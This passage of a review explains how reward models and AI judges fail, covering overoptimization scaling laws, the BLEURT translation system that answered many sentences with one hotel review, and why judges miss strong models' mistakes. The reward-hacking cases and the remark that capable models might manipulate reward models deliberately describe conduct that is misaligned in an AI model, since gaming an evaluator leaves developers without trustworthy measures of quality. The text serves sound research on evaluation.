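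Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) make the same point in general terms in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*. A small prediction error on the starting policy's outputs does not by itself guarantee a good trained policy, because the exponential can amplify mild errors where the reward is large.

Something close to the invented example happened with BLEURT, the translation metric whose developers had skewed their data to simulate better translations. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an English–German translation system to raise its BLEURT score. The system wrote 12 candidate translations of each sentence, and training made the ones with higher BLEURT scores more likely. The BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero.

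For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the trained system produced the same German passage praising a hotel's location and staff, regardless of the source text. For another 386, it produced a version that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT compares a translation only with the reference, and it scored this passage between 0.83 and 0.90 even when the reference was "123" or the single letter "a".

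Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation system's training data, so the system could easily write them, and BLEURT overrated them. No ordinary translation system would respond to more than a third of its input sentences with a hotel review, so testing BLEURT on ordinary systems could not have revealed the problem. The collapse did not occur in every setting. Training on BLEURT did no such damage when the system translated into English, and training on COMET raised COMET by 13% but lowered BLEU by 15%.

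### The overoptimization laws of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels for every measurement would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled pairs of answers instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized against a small model's score and treated the large model's score as the true reward. They scaled the true reward so that the starting policy averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

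They measured the distance between the new policy and the starting policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability of writing an answer to the starting policy's, averaged over answers the new policy writes. It is zero when the two policies are identical. In best-of-n sampling, the starting policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n.

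With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Roughly, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how fast overoptimization reduces the gain. Both depend on the optimization method and the reward model.

The true reward R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the reward is βd.

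As an invented example, let α be 1 and β be 0.2 for best-of-n, and let α be 0.6 and β be 0.2 for reinforcement learning:

| Distance d | Answers needed for best-of-n | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 1.90 | 100 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 2.50 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 3.16 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 7.39 | out of reach | – | 1.48 |
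| 20.09 | out of reach | – | 0.00 |

In an example with made-up numbers, the true reward from best-of-n peaks when choosing from 1,400 answers and is lower when choosing from 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at d = 7.39, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and by d = 20.09 the entire gain is lost. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning does need a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. The small reward model's score kept rising after the true reward had peaked, so a developer who watched only that score would not know when to stop.

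The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law from results with up to 1,000 answers. They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000, and the law fitted the new results well. The law for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small distances.

Both laws describe averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much less regular. Among ten answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a true reward of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the highest-scored one was about a tornado and had a true reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was about a pothole and had a true reward of 0.55.

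### Why the true reward falls

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with a score of c, the average true reward is

c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true reward. The score exaggerates progress, but a higher score still means a higher true reward on average, so the true reward would never start to fall as the score rose.

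Gao and colleagues think the downturn comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model could keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. On this interpretation, β measures how badly the reward model scores unfamiliar answers.

With larger reward models, β was smaller and the true reward peaked higher. This effect can be large because, in the law for reinforcement learning, the peak depends exponentially on β. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from d = 7.39 to d = 20.09 and roughly doubles the best true reward, from 1.48 to 3.01.

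The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher true reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But the true reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting policy, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the true reward. In this experiment, the reward model did not fail any sooner with the stronger policy, and KL divergence was a better guide to when it would fail than policy size.

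This evidence is limited because the researchers compared only two policy sizes, both from the GPT-3 generation. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for models that can. The large reward model stood in for human judges, but it had the same GPT-3 design as the small ones, so they may share errors that people would notice. Shared errors would make the small models look more reliable than they are.

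The laws also give an estimate of what a developer gains by collecting fresh labels during training. Suppose the developer trains a new reward model k times at equal intervals, and that α and β stay the same each time. Each stage covers a distance of d/k, and adding up the stages gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

In the invented example, using four stages instead of one would raise the true reward at d = 7.39 from 1.48 to 3.53. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it. It must fail when the number of stages, k, is large enough, because the law does not hold over very short distances.

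### What later work changed

Some newer training methods, such as the DPO objective that Singh and colleagues used for their judges, learn directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and they overoptimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward and found that the 2022 law for reinforcement learning fitted them well, but that a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall in true reward therefore seem more certain than the exact formula.

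Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. They saw only that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data helped after that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a rule for the best achievable reward. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, the gain over the starting policy is at most

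σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data doesn't help to choose among the rest. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so the benefit of comparisons grows very slowly with M.

They tested the rule on reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. As the number of training comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward was close to linear in √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest model. A line in log M fitted that model almost as well (0.990), but the square root fitted the larger models better.

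This 500-fold increase in the number of comparisons, M, raises √(log M) by only 40%. By the same theory, the KL divergence worth allowing grows with log M, so doubling the labels justifies only about 0.7 nats more. Collecting more labels on the starting policy's answers is therefore a slow way to keep a reward model valid as the policy moves further from its starting point.

The formula gives only an upper limit, so it explains why gains stop but not why the true reward then falls. Aouad and colleagues chose or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, so they have not shown that the formula holds for reinforcement learning.

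### Reweighting the old labels

The obvious way to fix a reward model that has drifted is to collect new labels on the current policy's answers, but these are expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tried to make better use of the old labels in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

They treat overoptimization as covariate shift under a misspecified model. Covariate shift means that the inputs (here, the policy's answers) change while the rule that connects them to labels (here, people's preferences) stays the same. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces that rule exactly.

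Even unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers give the reward model that is best for those answers, which is generally not the best one for the current policy. A straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve has the same problem. More data from that stretch will determine the line more precisely, but the line will still be wrong further along.

The correction gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the policy writes now. If π is the current policy and π₀ the starting one, a pair of answers y₁ and y₂ gets the weight

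w = π(y₁)π(y₂) / (π₀(y₁)π₀(y₂)).

For example, if the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write each answer in a pair, that pair counts nine times. The researchers alternated between training the policy and retraining the reward model on the reweighted labels. They also changed the penalty to keep the policy close to where it was at the start of each training stage, instead of close to the starting policy.

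A larger reward model again stood in for people. This table shows how often it preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer, after ordinary training and after training with two corrections:

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | With two corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
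| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The method won in every row, although only the first result is an average over several runs. It also won by 70.4% to 57.0% when GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the labels and judged the results.

It is much less clear that reweighting caused these gains. Weights like these can vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 in the language-model experiments. At that power, a pair that has become a million times more likely counts only 1.4% more than before, so the reward model was trained on almost the same data as at the start.

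Another comparison, with one run per method, points to the penalty instead. Ordinary training achieved 59.6%, changing only the penalty achieved 67.5%, and the full method achieved 71.7%, so the new penalty accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The rest could come from reweighting or simply from retraining the reward model, because the penalty-only run kept the original reward model throughout.

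The better evidence for the theory comes from a small artificial task in which Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights. The original reward model quickly became less accurate on the current policy's outputs, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Reweighting made the reward model accurate again near the current policy, and the policy then came close to the best possible result in three stages.

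### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark such as RewardBench 2, which measures how often a reward model ranks the preferred answer to a prompt above the rejected ones. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested whether this accuracy predicts how much a policy improves. They trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. A separate reward model provided the true reward.

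A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the policy's improvement. Disagreement between the benchmark's labels and the true reward cannot explain this, because the researchers had relabeled the benchmark with the same model that supplied the true reward. Accuracy on the prompts used for training predicted improvement much better, but the correlation still stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

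With 13 reward models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in six, so the exact values matter less than the absence of a strong relation. The training runs were also of fixed length, so a reward model could have done badly either because the policy improved slowly under it, as in the proof by Razin and colleagues, or because it rewarded the wrong behavior.

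Part of the problem is that ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues proved that some mistakes are harmless in training and others can help. In a simulation, a policy began with a probability of 0.5 on a mediocre answer, whose correct reward was 0.8, and a much lower probability on the best answer, whose correct reward was 1. Training on the correct rewards first concentrated the policy on the mediocre answer, where it stalled. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre answer a reward of −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

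They used this theory to design a better accuracy measure. Training generally makes answers with below-average scores less likely, so the measure ignores a ranking mistake if every rejected answer scores below the average of the policy's own answers. It usually predicted the training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with them were still below 0.4. A developer needs sample answers from the policy to calculate the measure, so the same reward model can have a different accuracy for each policy.

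In 2022, Gao and colleagues found more encouraging evidence, though they called it weak. When reward models with similar losses on held-out comparisons each picked the best of 1,000 answers, their picks tended to have similar true rewards. Those comparisons came from the policy the researchers were optimizing, whereas RewardBench 2 uses different prompts and ready-made answers.

### A judge that stayed accurate during training

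An evaluator can stay valid while a policy trains against it. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used an AI judge with about 26 billion parameters to reward a much smaller policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems. The judge read each solution and estimated the probability that its final answer was correct, without seeing the correct answer. They had calibrated the judge's probabilities on 1,024 labeled solutions from four other models, and they kept the judge fixed during training.

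Over 100 training steps, the policy wrote 25,600 solutions. On these, the judge had an AUROC of 0.956 and a calibration error of 0.074. The judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, whereas overoptimization would have pushed the score above it. On a separate set of 500 problems, the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the right answers gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%.

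Like the pooled correlations that Landesberg examined, this AUROC can overstate how well the judge chose between solutions to the same problem. The policy wrote eight solutions to each problem. When exactly one was correct, the judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

Something other than the judge's special design probably prevented overoptimization. A second judge, built on the same underlying language model but read out in the ordinary way, had an AUROC of 0.943 and also kept underrating the policy. The policy trained against this second judge reached 75.5%, too close to the first judge's 76.8% to show which judge trains better.

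Other features of the experiment probably made grading easier for both judges. The judges had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, and every problem had a definite answer. The policy also improved by less than five points, so it may not have moved far from its starting point. A longer run, or a policy as capable as the judge, would be a harder test. The company was also testing its own product, and did one run per reward.

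The judge did worse in a 50-step run on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. Its AUROC was 0.89, and its average score was 0.28 although only 17% of the solutions were correct. The policy gained 1.9 points on the separate problems, compared with 3.1 from training on the right answers. The judge was probably miscalibrated for such hard problems, because it had been calibrated on solutions that were right 36% of the time. Drift during training does not seem to be the cause, since the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10% throughout. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the judge with about a hundred labeled solutions to hard problems.

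## General-purpose models judging models as strong as themselves

A developer whose judge has drifted could prompt the newest general-purpose model to grade instead. The GenEval audit gives this some support, because the only vision judge newer than all eight generators also graded them best. But when the newest model is the one that needs grading, a stronger judge may not be available.

### How many human labels a judge can save

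Prompted judges make systematic errors, which developers can correct with a small set of human labels. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's 10,000 answers. People label 500 of those answers and pass 10 percentage points more of them than the judge does. Adding that difference gives a corrected score of 90%. This estimate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is, because the correction comes from the same model's answers. Its precision depends heavily on the 500 labels.

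Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, calculated the most that any such correction can achieve. They treat the true verdict and the judge's verdict on each answer as pass or fail. If ρ is the correlation between the two over one model's answers, any unbiased method needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as an evaluation without a judge, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

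Their main theorem applies when the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the model being graded is right. Then ρ² is at most one half, so using the judge can save at most half of the labels.

With the model's accuracy and the judge's agreement rate fixed, the only free quantity in the proof is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. The correlation ρ is highest when that share is 0% or 100%. At 0%, ρ² is at most 1/9. At 100%, ρ² is highest when the model's accuracy and the judge's agreement rate both equal the same number x. It is then (2x − 1)/(2x), which approaches one half as x approaches 1.

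Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge with 90% agreement misgrades 10 of the answers. If the judge catches all 10 wrong answers, it must also reject 10 right ones, so half of its 20 rejections are mistaken.

In this invented example, three judges grade that model, and each agrees with the true verdict on 90% of its answers. The last column shows how many labels a developer needs to match the precision of 1,000 labels without a judge:

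| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Model's score according to the judge | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 88.9% | 100% | 80% | 556 |
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 82% | 610 |
| Lenient | 98% | 18% | 96% | 934 |

The lenient judge agrees with the true verdicts as often as the others do, but it saves almost nothing. The uncorrected scores also differ by 16 points. In general, a judge with 90% agreement can overrate or underrate a model by up to 10 points, so its uncorrected scores are certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores are more than 20 points apart.

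A judge can even rank a better model below a worse one. Suppose a judge answers two-option questions itself, gets 84% right, and accepts a model's answer if it matches the judge's. A model that is right wherever the judge is right, and on 90% of questions overall, matches the judge on 94%. A better model that is also right wherever the judge is, and on 95% overall, matches it on only 89%, because the judge is wrong on the extra questions this model gets right. Dorner and colleagues show that such a judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most 11%.

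In their experiments, the savings in labels rarely reached the theoretical limit. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the best possible saving exceeded one half only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 saved less than half the labels for each of the six models it graded, including some far weaker than itself. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings, but Llama-3.1-405B still saved less than half when it graded the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

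A judge usually saves even less when a developer wants to compare two versions of one system. Both versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only the tasks where they differ carry information about which is better. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derived a formula for this. Suppose a judge makes each label worth τ labels when grading one version. Under simplifying assumptions, each label is then worth

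1 + (τ − 1)(1 − r)/(1 − e)

labels for the comparison, where r is the correlation between the two versions' results and e is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. If τ is 1.64, r is 0.7 and e is 0.2, each label is worth only 1.24. When Li compared versions of coding agents on 80 labeled tasks, adding a judge narrowed the margin of error by 5%, about as much as labeling nine more tasks.

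### When the limit does not apply

The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, but for some tasks judging is far easier. For example, checking a factorization only requires multiplying the factors, while finding them can be very hard.

Reference answers can also make judging easier. A judge given a reliable reference only has to compare two texts, so it may be right more often than the model it grades. But people then have to write the references, and the judge can still misgrade a correct answer that differs from the reference.

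A judge that is much stronger than the model can also save more labels. If it makes a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, it can cut the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. To save 90% of the labels, the judge must therefore make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. That is plausible when a leading model grades a small, cheap one, but not when it grades its own successor.

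A developer who only wants to rank models may not need an accurate judge. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the correct label 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. It ranked ten leading models almost perfectly, because its errors did not depend on which model it was grading. By contrast, Llama-3-70B answered 79% of MMLU questions correctly but ranked the same models badly.

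### Are stronger models' mistakes harder to catch?

In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, judges caught far fewer of the mistakes made by strong generators than of those made by weak ones. A better judge did not solve this problem. When the researchers used judges to filter out wrong answers, GPT-4o's advantage as a judge over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the generators became stronger. With strong generators, filtering with either judge raised accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points.

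Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging solutions. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between the two abilities was above 0.9. But on hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy leveled off at about 65%, even for the most capable judges in the study. Those judges were GPT-4o and open models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better.

Li found a similar pattern with newer judges. Li gave 250 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark to 35 coding agents, which shared a scaffold but mostly ran on different models. Each agent wrote a patch (a change to the program's code) for each problem, and automated tests checked whether it worked. The agents solved between 20% and 78% of the problems. Three judges, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol, read each problem and patch and predicted whether the patch worked.

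All three judges accepted a larger share of failed patches from stronger agents. GPT-6 Sol, the strictest, accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's. When Li compared failed patches for the same problem, the judges' acceptance rate was still 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents, so the pattern was not due to agents failing on different problems. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' working patches, but by a smaller margin. The pattern also appeared with eight agents that used a different scaffold.

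Tests sometimes reject correct code. If this happens more often to strong agents, some of the judgments that Li counted as mistakes were correct. Human reviewers have not yet checked the patches independently.

Over 20 pairs of successive versions, the judges overstated the newer version's gain by 2.8 points on average. After one change to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests showed a drop of 0.4 points, while two of the judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. GenEval's drift, by contrast, hid real progress. A developer therefore can't assume that an outdated evaluator will only understate progress.

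### Why judge benchmarks look better

Benchmarks for judges give a more optimistic picture. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on several of them, including JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers labeled for correctness, and MT-Bench, which records human preferences. These are the shares of verdicts that matched the labels for six of the judges:

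| Judge | Released | JudgeBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 75.1% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 83.6% |

JudgeBench dates from 2024, so the 2026 judges were grading answers by much older models. Their scores show that a new model can often find an old model's mistakes. GPT-4o, released the same year as the benchmark, did much worse on the same pairs. Chang and colleagues tested 25 judges on small agents, so their results also provide little evidence about how well models judge others as strong as themselves.

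Newer judges did barely better than older ones on MT-Bench. People often disagree about which of two acceptable answers is better, and a more capable judge cannot remove that disagreement. Upgrading a judge therefore seems to help most when answers are clearly right or wrong.

*RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark generator, uses GPT-5.5 to write its test conversations. It rates judges on the Elo scale used for chess players, and the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores nearly 1,200 points above the worst, gpt-oss-20b. Newer material can thus separate judges that an old benchmark no longer separates. But Elo measures only relative strength, so the gap doesn't show whether even the best judge is accurate enough.

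### Errors that judge and model share

A judge is most useful when it can correctly answer questions that the graded model gets wrong. If both would give the same wrong answer, the judge will mark that answer as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. In its simplest form it is

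(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, they exceed that by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5. The researchers' full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account.

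Nine judges then graded free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

Part of this effect arises because good models resemble each other. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. However, they measured accuracy on the multiple-choice version, so differences between the two formats could explain some of the remaining correlation.

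Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If this trend has continued, new judges may share more errors with the models they grade than earlier judges did. Choosing a judge from another company avoids the most obviously related models but does not guarantee that the judge's errors are independent of the graded model's.

Adding more judges also helps less than one might expect. When Yang and colleagues took the majority vote of five verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, its accuracy on one test rose from 46.3% to only 48.2%, because the model usually repeated its mistakes. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

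### Do judges favor their own family?

A judge shows self-preference, which is narrower than shared error, when it favors outputs from itself or related models more than their quality deserves. Recent results are mixed, and several studies found no clear effect.

Li examined expert-labeled runs of web agents and found that a Claude 3.7 judge accepted Claude's failed runs 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. This probably reflects more convincing failures rather than self-preference, because all 15 evaluators in that data accepted Claude's failures more often, by an average of 5.0 points. A Qwen judge did accept Qwen's successful runs 10.8 points more often, while a Llama judge was stricter with Llama's failures, as the other evaluators were. With 14 such comparisons, a few differences could also arise by chance.

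*Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports that judges were not lenient toward models from their own company. Its evidence is that each judge agreed least with human experts on those models, but this is weak evidence because excessive leniency would also lower agreement. A more direct test would check whether each judge passed more of those models' answers than the experts did.

Two other null results concern rankings. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), small judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each regraded answers from one model of each company. The choice of judge did not significantly change how the models compared. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026), the judges came out in almost the same order whether the researchers measured their agreement with a GPT model or with a Claude model. But both standards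 were AI models, so errors that all the companies' models share would not show up.

Some researchers try to prevent the problem by hiding who wrote each text. *CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this when GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded stories by twelve models. This prevents a judge from reacting to the writer's name, but the judge may still prefer a familiar style or share the writer's mistakes.

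These results suggest that judges' bias toward models from their own family is a smaller problem than their tendency to accept strong models' mistakes. A developer can reduce this bias by using judges from several companies, but in Li's study stronger agents misled judges from both OpenAI and Google more easily than weaker agents did.

### Is a newer judge a better judge?

Yang and colleagues tested whether larger or newer models are better judges. They used four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. On three sets of answer pairs, they checked whether each judge was significantly more accurate than the next smaller or older one.

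Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a gain that held up after they corrected for the number of tests, and only on two of the three sets. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a significant difference, and accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 points. Even the largest Qwen3 model was not always more accurate than the smallest, and no judge was best on every set:

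| Test set | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM, broad topics | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Sample from Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |

The study covers only two families, so it doesn't show that new releases rarely improve judging. Norman and colleagues found large differences between older and newer models on JudgeBench. But they also found that rankings of judges depend on the test. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A developer replacing a judge should compare the candidates on the kind of output they will grade.

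A new judge can give the same verdict every time and still be biased, so checking its consistency is not enough. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had a reliability above 0.95 over repeated runs but strongly favored answers in one position. They showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away from that, and Qwen 3 8B was 19.2.

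### Why scores from different judges are not comparable

Suppose an old judge gave the answers from last year's model 70 points, and a new judge gives those same answers 77 and this year's model 74. On the new judge's scale, this year's model is 3 points worse. Comparing its 74 with the old judge's 70 would make it appear 4 points better, because the new judge scored last year's answers 7 points higher.

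Two judges that are each right on 80% of answers can still disagree on up to 40% of them, and one may be much stricter than the other. In *Legal Research Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 agreed with experts at nearly the same overall rate, but GPT-5.4 wrongly failed items about 1.3 times as often as it wrongly passed them. The Claude and Gemini judges were stricter, with a ratio of more than 3.

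Strictness matters even more when an answer has to pass every item on a list. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the items that should pass, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer with ten items passes 82% of the time. If the judge wrongly fails 5%, the same answer passes only 60% of the time.

Judges can also weigh the same qualities differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 judges to choose between answers and to compare them separately on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. The main analysis left out two judges with severe position bias. Among the rest, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the single-quality comparisons. For one pair of answers about home workouts, 8 judges preferred one and 11 the other, but all 19 rated the same answer as more specific.

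The researchers estimated how much weight each judge gave to each quality. The weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges, even within a model family. Gemma-3-27B put more weight on empathy than on correctness, whereas Gemma-4-31B put more weight on following instructions than on correctness. Replacing one with the other would therefore change what a high score means. The judges also disagreed about facts, and those that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

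Cao and colleagues partly corrected these differences by fitting new weights to a set of reference labels. This raised average agreement with the labels on new pairs from 66.5% to 72.0% without changing the judges. Fitting the same weights for an old judge and its replacement could bring their standards closer.

### Linking old and new scores with a fixed labeled set

A developer can connect two judges' scores by having both grade the same human-labeled answers. Suppose the old judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones, while the new judge accepts 95% and 15%. If a judge accepts a share a of correct answers and c of incorrect ones, and passes a share s of a model's answers, the estimated share of correct answers is

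(s − c) / (a − c).

A score of 72% from the old judge then corresponds to (0.72 − 0.30)/0.60, or 70%, of the answers being correct. A score of 71% from the new judge also corresponds to 70%, since (0.71 − 0.15)/0.80 = 0.70.

This conversion works only while the judges' error rates stay the same. Suppose a later model is also right 70% of the time but makes subtler mistakes, and the new judge accepts 30% of its wrong answers instead of 15%. The judge then accepts 75.5% of the model's answers, and the formula converts this to an estimated accuracy of 75.6%. The raw scores show a false gain of 4.5 points, which the correction increases to 5.6.

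Regrading the old labeled answers would not reveal the problem, because neither those answers nor the judge has changed. As Li points out, a fixed labeled set can show that a judge is stable but not that it is valid for new outputs.

Li also measured the effect of reusing old error rates. In the coding study, correcting a new version's score with the judge's error rates on the previous version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of the increase came from the correction amplifying sampling noise. For the web agents, the same kind of correction, using another agent's error rates, raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

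The safer approach is to label a sample of both versions' outputs on the same tasks. In simulations with the web agents, 80 labeled tasks gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true difference 94.1% of the time. Intervals from the judges' verdicts alone contained it only 76.7% of the time.

### Human ratings can drift too

The people who supply the labels may also change their standards. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea was the same in both rounds, but the participants didn't know this.

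The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which chance could explain. Individual ratings were much less stable. The reliability of the two ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice. A person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that their opinion had changed. The relative importance participants gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable.

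Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The new ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared after they subtracted the change in ratings of the repeated idea. This does not prove that drift in the ratings caused the evaluator's apparent success, because the correction relied on a single idea per person and the average change in its rating was uncertain.

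The study still shows why a developer should be careful when comparing new human labels with old ones. If raters pass 80% of this year's outputs and other raters passed 75% of last year's, the difference could come from the outputs or from the raters. Asking the new raters to grade some of last year's outputs, mixed in with the new ones, would help separate the two effects.
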